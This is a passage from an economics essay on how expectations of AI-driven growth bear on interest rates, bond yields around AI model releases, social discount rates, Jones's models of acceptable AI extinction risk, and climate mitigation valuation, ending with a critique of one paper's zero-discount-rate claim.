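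The Euler equation still holds for people AI has left behind, but it uses the growth rate of their own consumption. If they expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, then with ρ = 1% and η = 1 they will lend at an interest rate of zero. With the economy's 11% growth rate, the Ramsey rule gives 12%. A government that took its discount rate from bond yields in such an economy would be using the rate that suits the people left behind.

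Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, gets both high and low rates from one model, at different times. During an AI investment boom, firms' demand for funds pushes the interest rate up. The AI capital they install then shifts income from workers to capital owners, who save more as they grow wealthier. Once the boom is over, the interest rate settles at

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is the capital owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If θW rises from 1 to 3, the rate falls by half.

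In Caballero's model, the economy reaches this point only if investors overvalue AI for a while. If they correct their valuations before firms have installed enough capital, the economy returns to where it began. The lower rate applies to an economy that has become richer and then stopped growing, so it does not contradict the prediction of high rates while consumption is growing fast.

### Bond yields around AI releases

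If the prospect of AI affects interest rates, yields should move when investors learn something new about it. Andrews and Farboodi, in the July 2026 version of their study, looked at US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Ordinary Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell. Much of the movement came in the two or three weeks before a release, when some outsiders already had access to the model.

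Thirty events is a small sample, and 16 of them fall in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. To test whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that the probability of a movement this large by chance was about 4% over 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% over 30 days on either side. A second test, which shifts the series of yields forwards or backwards in time, gave 8% and 15% for the same two windows.

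They then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13). Yields fell clearly around the first group (p < 0.01 in the shorter window) but did not change significantly around the second. The ten-year TIPS yield also tended to fall more when the forecast moved further towards earlier AI, with a rank correlation of 0.61. In the longer window that correlation drops to 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

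The declines around the first group keep their direction when any three releases are left out. They also remain after controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved similarly.

Good news about AI thus went with lower yields, the reverse of what Chow and colleagues would predict if the news made investors expect a boom. It could still fit their theory if the releases made investors less worried about extinction, but a loss of hope in unlimited abundance would affect bond prices in the same way. A bond's price today depends on how much investors will value a dollar in each possible future. A dollar is worth nothing after extinction, because nobody is left to value it, or in a world where everyone already has whatever they want, so neither future adds anything to the price. If their combined probability is q,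 the price of the bond is 1 − q times what it would be if neither could happen.

Andrews and Farboodi show that changes in q are not the whole explanation. An ordinary Treasury and a TIPS that mature on the same day both become worthless in the extreme futures, so a change in q alone would move their prices in the same proportion. Around the releases, ordinary Treasuries maturing in nine years or more gained value relative to TIPS, which suggests investors also came to expect less inflation.

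The standard theory also has trouble explaining the size of the declines. A simple version with a single representative saver and η = 2 implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme future by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. If expected growth fell, investors came to expect growth about 1.5 points slower after three years of AI progress. If the probability fell, they must have started with an annual probability of at least 2.93%, which alone would add about three points to real yields, yet the ten-year US real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

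Such numbers make the rival explanations more attractive. One is Maresca's second model. Another is Caballero's account of high-saving capital owners, since people who become wealthy from AI may put part of their gains into safe bonds. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer a third, arguing that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its debt safer. Investors would then accept a lower yield on Treasuries without changing their view of their own future consumption. However, the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. The gap between corporate and government yields also did not widen around the good news, as it might have if only government debt had become safer.

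Daniel Björkegren found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This pattern would fit the distributional explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but it does not rule out the other explanations.

None of these explanations shows why yields did not rise when the Metaculus date moved further away. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even those releases were mildly good news. The forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of half a percentage point around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

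### Why real yields have risen since 2020

Real interest rates in the United States are higher than they were in 2020, which might look like the start of the rise Chow and colleagues predicted. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimated the natural rate of interest, or r\*, daily from the prices of TIPS. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They used four models that strip out the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, and found that the natural rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

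They then added up the changes within three-day windows around different kinds of news. The natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the model, around 26 AI releases. It rose by an average of 0.23 points, about a fifth of the total increase, around 52 events that changed the outlook for the federal budget. It fell by 0.23 points around Federal Reserve meetings. Most of the rise therefore happened on other days, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle.

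This study uses almost the same AI dates as Andrews and Farboodi, so the two are not independent evidence, but its much shorter windows make it less likely that unrelated news caused the declines. Both studies would miss beliefs about AI that spread gradually, through company earnings calls or people's own use of the technology.

A 25% chance of a boom would add about one percentage point to the 30-year yield in the table above. But other forces have moved interest rates by much more. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes a fall of about five points in advanced economies over half a century to changes in the supply of and demand for capital. Growing government debt and the partial break-up of global capital markets could now be pushing rates up.

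AI could also raise yields even if no one expects explosive growth. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. He argues that firms will borrow to invest in AI and that workers who expect higher wages will save less. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, by contrast, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow the Fed to keep interest rates lower.

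The timing also suggests that expectations of transformative AI don't explain the whole rise. Most of it came between 2021 and 2023, but Americans' Google searches showed little interest in AI until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

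## How faster growth changes the value of distant benefits

A government that expects faster growth should not lower its valuation of all long-term projects equally. Faster growth makes a fixed sum due in 50 years worth far less today, but it hardly changes the present value of saving a life then, because richer people would give up much more money for an extra year of life.

### A fixed sum, a share of income and a year of life

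The growth term of the Ramsey rule applies in full to a fixed sum, but many benefits grow with the economy. A flood barrier protects more valuable buildings as a city gets richer, and economists often measure climate damage as a share of output. A benefit that stays a constant share of income grows at rate g, which offsets part of the discounting:

ρ + ηg − g = ρ + (η − 1)g

Faster growth raises the discount rate, but it also makes a benefit larger if the benefit is a fixed share of future income. With η = 1, these two effects cancel. If ρ is 1%, avoiding a loss of 1% of income 50 years from now is worth about 0.6% of today's income at any growth rate. With η = 2, each point of growth adds two points to the discount rate but only one to the growth of the benefit. Avoiding the same loss is then worth 0.223% of today's income if growth is 2%, and 0.004% if growth is 10%.

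A year of life brings wellbeing u(c). Dividing by u′(c), the wellbeing from one more dollar, gives its value in money, which in year t is u(cₜ)/u′(cₜ). Multiplying this by the discount factor, e^(−ρt) · u′(cₜ)/u′(c₀), gives the value today:

e^(−ρt) · u(cₜ)/u′(c₀)

The u′(cₜ) cancels, and the growth term goes with it. Growth now matters only because a year lived in greater comfort is somewhat better.

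How much better depends on the utility function. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calibrates one from the value that Americans place on their lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from typical estimates of $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. With η = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, this implies

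u(c) = 7 − 1/c

In this function, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones does not calculate the value of a distant year of life, but it can be derived from the function. After 50 years, wellbeing is 6.63 with 2% growth and 6.99 with 10% growth. Discounting at ρ = 1% a year, a year of life at that date is therefore worth 4.0 years of today's consumption with 2% growth and 4.2 with 10% growth.

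| Benefit in 50 years | η = 1, 2% growth | η = 1, 10% growth | η = 2, 2% growth | η = 2, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed $1 | $0.223 | $0.004 | $0.082 | $0.00003 |
| A share of income that equals $1 today | $0.607 | $0.607 | $0.223 | $0.004 |
| A year of life, in years of today's consumption | 4.2 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The last row is stable because two large effects largely offset each other. With η = 2 and 10% growth, people in year 50 would value a year of life at about 154,000 times what an average person consumes in a year today, and the discount factor divides that by about 36,000. An agency that raised its discount rate to 21% but left the value of a year of life at $250,000 would value a year saved in 50 years at $7.

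### The extinction risk worth taking for faster growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should accept a risk of human extinction in return for the growth AI could bring. The 2023 working paper version begins with a simple case in which people choose how long to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, a ratio equal to the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

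"The A.I. Dilemma" models an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. In this model, people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, up from six times today. With η = 1, this multiple rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With η = 2, the multiple reaches ten after consumption has risen by just 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the target multiple is five, which is below today's six, so people should never switch the AI on.

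Jones's fuller model offers a permanent choice. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year for ever. With AI it grows at 10%, but everyone may die on the day people adopt it. For η above 1, total welfare for each person alive today, with today's consumption set to 1, is

W = ū/d − 1/[(η − 1)(d + (η − 1)g)]

where ū is the ceiling on wellbeing and d is the discount rate on wellbeing, equal to ρ minus the birth rate plus the death rate. The term ū/d is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the ceiling from now on. The other term is the amount by which actual lives fall short of it. Growth shrinks that shortfall at the rate (η − 1)g, the same expression that appears in the discount rate for a share of income.

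With η = 2, a ceiling of 7 and d = 2%, the ceiling term is 350. The shortfall is 25 at 2% growth and 8.3 at 10%, so AI that causes this increase in growth raises welfare from 325 to 341.7. Developing it is worth the risk only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. Infinite consumption would eliminate the remaining shortfall of 8.3 but raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1%. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity".

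Longer lives have a much larger effect. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers d to 1.5%, which raises the ceiling term from 350 to 467. The table gives the highest one-time extinction risk worth taking in each case.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
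| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With η at 1 or below, wellbeing has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1, which imply a ceiling. Poorer people are further from that ceiling, so they would accept more risk. With η = 2, a person who consumes half the American average would accept a 14% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, twice the risk the average American would accept.

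### Giving future people more weight

A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model. If AI does not reduce mortality, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate d approaches zero, because extinction would destroy an almost unlimited future, and even infinite consumption would improve that future only slightly.

If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises instead. In one of Jones's examples, where ρ minus the birth rate is −0.45% and η = 2, people should accept a 3.1% risk for infinite consumption alone and a 91% risk if mortality also halves. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and with so little discounting the extra people account for most of the total wellbeing. Jones shows that the acceptable risk can be high even without permanent population growth. If a constant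 number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans doubles the eventual population, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%.

Later changes to the model lower the 91% figure to 25%. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, describes a version with separate discount rates for people's own later years and for a planner's valuation of later generations. Someone who discounts their own life at 1% a year gains only a third more lifetime wellbeing when life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, which justifies a risk of at most 25%. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, also gives 25% and adds that the willingness to take large risks for lower mortality remains even at a social discount rate of zero. Without longer lives, the slides put the acceptable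 risk at 2% or less for η of 2 or 3, somewhat lower than in the working paper.

### Objections to Jones's model

All the large acceptable risks for longer lives depend on treating extinction as many individual deaths. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same danger. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) separate the two because having children can partly or fully hedge against individual mortality, depending on the assumptions, but can't protect against extinction. Extinction risk therefore always belongs in the discount rate, while individual mortality may not.

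The fixed ceiling is also doubtful. Houlden relays Philip Trammell's point that new medicines and other products may make possible a better life than any amount of money could buy today. If the inventions that came with infinite consumption raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk in Jones's formula would rise from 7.1% to 19%. The same doubt about new goods weakens the link between growth and interest rates.

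Jones also leaves out what people could do to make AI safer before adopting it. Houlden adds a six-month pause that cuts the annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming 30% growth once AI is running. The pause raises welfare by 3.27% in the most favourable case but lowers it in most others because it delays the gains from growth. It helps only when η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. In 2025 Houlden reported an error in a related calculation of the best length for a pause. With the corrected code, pausing is better than not pausing in some additional cases.

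Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. In the March 2025 draft, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile in most scenarios, and the best amount averages above 8% across simulations. These results leave out any benefit to future generations. Because the people who benefit are already alive and the danger falls within 5 to 20 years, the discount rate matters much less than how well the spending works. If the risk is low and safety work is ineffective, the best amount to spend can be zero.

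### Climate mitigation

A ton of carbon dioxide emitted today may destroy property, reduce output, damage ecosystems and kill people decades from now. Growth affects the present value of each loss differently, so no single adjustment to the discount rate can show how AI changes the case for cutting emissions.

If damage stays a constant share of output, the effect of faster growth on the value of avoiding it depends on η. With Stern's η of 1, growth cancels out. At his ρ of 0.1%, avoiding a 1% loss of income in 50 years is worth 0.95% of today's income whether or not AI speeds up growth. With Nordhaus's η of 2 and the ρ of 1% used in the examples above, it is worth 0.22% of today's income at 2% growth and 0.004% at 10%. Raising growth from 2% to 10% would therefore widen the gap between the two valuations from a factor of about four to more than 200.

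Fast growth makes the moral case for Nordhaus's η easy to see. After 50 years of 10% growth, people would be about 150 times as rich as those now paying to cut emissions. It would be odd to ask a household today to give up a holiday to make those people slightly richer.

A high return on capital is a separate reason to spend less on mitigation, and it does not depend on views about inequality. If capital returns 20% a year, as it could in a fully automated economy, a government could invest $45 today and have $1 million in 50 years to compensate people for climate damage. Spending $1,000 now to prevent that $1 million of damage would leave future people with less than investing the $1,000 would. If the damage grows with incomes, and incomes grow at 9.5% a year, the government would need to invest about $5,200 today to cover a loss that would be $1 million at today's incomes.

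But the government has to create the fund, leave the money invested through half a century of elections, and then pay it to the people who suffer the damage. If it cites the 20% return but spends the money on something else, nobody gets compensated. The method also fails where money cannot make up for the loss.

### Damage that growth cannot repair

Growth does not produce more coral reefs. Suppose the amount people would pay to keep a reef rises by p a year, measured in ordinary goods. The discount rate for the reef is then

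ρ + ηg − p

If people enjoy the reef equally however rich they are, p equals ηg and the growth term cancels, as it does for a year of life. With η = 2, ρ = 1% and 10% growth, the discount rate is then 1%. If people would instead always give up the same share of their income for the reef, p equals g and the discount rate is 11%. AI could lower p, for instance by making it cheap to regrow coral, but a species that nobody can recreate would remain just as scarce.

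Irreversible damage also lasts, so much of the loss falls on people who are not yet very rich. With ρ = 1% and η = 2, a permanent loss of 1% of income that begins now is worth 33% of one year's income at 2% growth and 9% at 10% growth. The faster growth reduces the value of this permanent loss by less than three quarters, but it reduces the value of the same loss confined to year 50 by 98%.

Irreversibility matters even more because the boom may never come. If a country postpones mitigation because it expects AI growth, but growth stays at 2%, it cannot restore a melted ice sheet and will lack the great wealth it expected to use for adaptation. If it cuts emissions and the boom does arrive, it will have wasted some money, but its descendants will be so rich that the loss will barely affect them.

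### Victims who do not share in the growth

A farmer whose consumption stays at today's level has a growth term of zero in the Ramsey rule, whatever happens to GDP. Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption, then half the population has 10% annual growth for 50 years and the other half has none. With ρ = 1% and η = 1, a fixed dollar of damage avoided in year 50, spread evenly over everyone, is worth 30 cents today. It would be worth 22 cents if everyone had 2% growth. A sufficiently unequal boom can therefore make mitigation more valuable than slow, evenly shared growth would. Applying the Ramsey rule to average consumption ignores this inequality and gives a value of less than one cent.

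With 148 times today's consumption, each person in the rich half could double a farmer's consumption for less than 1% of their own. Such transfers, if they happen, would help the farmers far more cheaply than mitigation does today. But rich countries could already make many such transfers and do not, so a government deciding on emissions now should estimate how much its successors will actually give.

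### The claim that AI makes the discount rate zero

One working paper on AI and climate discounting reaches the opposite conclusion from the Ramsey rule. Ayoki (2025), in *Artificially created scarcity*, argues that AI will drive the social discount rate to zero, and proposes that governments use a zero rate for climate projects and similar public goods with benefits after 2050. Ayoki's formula is

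r = ρ + ηg − Ω

where Ω is the value of completing long-term projects sooner with AI's help. In the paper's central calibration Ω equals ρ + ηg by 2040, leaving a rate of 0.07%. If AI spreads more slowly, the rate settles at 1.1%.

Subtracting Ayoki's Ω from the discount rate, ρ + ηg, is a mistake. If AI lets a government finish a reforestation project in 20 years instead of 30, the benefits arrive earlier and the project's present value rises at an unchanged discount rate. Lowering the rate as well counts the gain twice. It also raises the value of projects that AI does not accelerate. Ayoki defines Ω as the change in a project's value over time divided by the marginal utility of consumption, which is not a percentage per year and so cannot be subtracted from ρ + ηg. Ayoki has also already used a discount rate to calculate the project's value.

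Elsewhere Ayoki sets ρ to zero and states that r falls to zero because consumption growth is bounded. But bounded growth can still be positive, and at 2% growth with η = 2, the rate is 4% even when ρ = 0. At 10% growth with the same η and ρ = 1%, Ω would have to reach 21 percentage points to bring the rate to zero.

Ayoki suggests checking the prediction against the yield on 50-year inflation-linked bonds. That would be a weak test even in 2040, since low yields could also mean that investors expect slow growth or that the people who buy safe bonds aren't benefiting from the boom.

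The cheaper clean technology in Ayoki's model does affect climate policy, partly by strengthening the case for waiting. Ayoki cites a projection that AI will help cut the cost of capturing a ton of carbon dioxide from the air from $150 to $30 by 2035. At those prices, a government that waits until 2035 can remove five times as much carbon for the same money, even at a discount rate of zero. It has to weigh that saving against the damage the carbon does in the meantime, including any that later removal cannot undo.
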